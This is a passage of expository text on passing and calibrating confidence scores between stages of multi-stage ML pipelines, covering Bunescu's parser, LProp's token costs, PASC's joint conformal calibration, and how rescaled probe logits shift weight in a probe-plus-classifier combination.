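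The computation needed to pass scores forward depends mostly on whether the system has to produce new information. Bunescu could not practically calculate every probability exactly, because some of his parser's features depend on the labels of four words at once, and 46 possible labels give about 4.5 million combinations. Treating the labels as independent and ignoring the unlikely ones made the method practical and kept most of the gain (88.66% to 88.67%, compared with 88.70% for a more exact version). LProp used on average 61% fewer tokens than the method based on stated confidence and 71% fewer than *UProp*, because it neither writes out reflections nor samples new paths. Those figures don't compare it with a pipeline that passes on only the answer, which would presumably use even fewer tokens.

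The need for calibration depends on how the later stage uses the score. Multiplying raw probabilities, as Sutton and McCallum did, requires them to mean the same thing for every candidate. Anthropic's weighted sum is less demanding because only the relative scale of the two logits matters. Doubling both logits and the threshold would leave every verdict unchanged. A trained second stage can learn how much weight to give its input, although Bunescu still converted the parser's scores into calibrated probabilities first, because the standard conversion can greatly exaggerate high scores.

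Calibrating each stage separately can also fail when every stage has to be right. *PASC* (2026) tests this in pipelines whose stages pass on sets of possible answers, as RACER does with sets of models. It sets one cutoff for the whole pipeline, using each labelled example's worst score at any stage. In a three-stage system for identifying names in text, the correct answer stayed in the set at every stage 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% with separate calibration. The average set was the same size under both methods, so the improvement did not come from passing on more answers. With six stages, separate calibration gave only 53%, which is what six independent stages at 90% would produce. PASC's guarantee, like other conformal guarantees, holds only while new inputs resemble the labelled ones.

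A stage that relies on another stage's scores is also harder to update. Shi and colleagues note that a new language model may require refitting the parts of LProp that read its internal states. Anthropic's probe depends on the activations of the model it protects, so a new model needs a new probe. If the new probe's logits were typically twice as large, the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would give the probe more than twice the classifier's influence, even if neither the probe nor the classifier had become more accurate.
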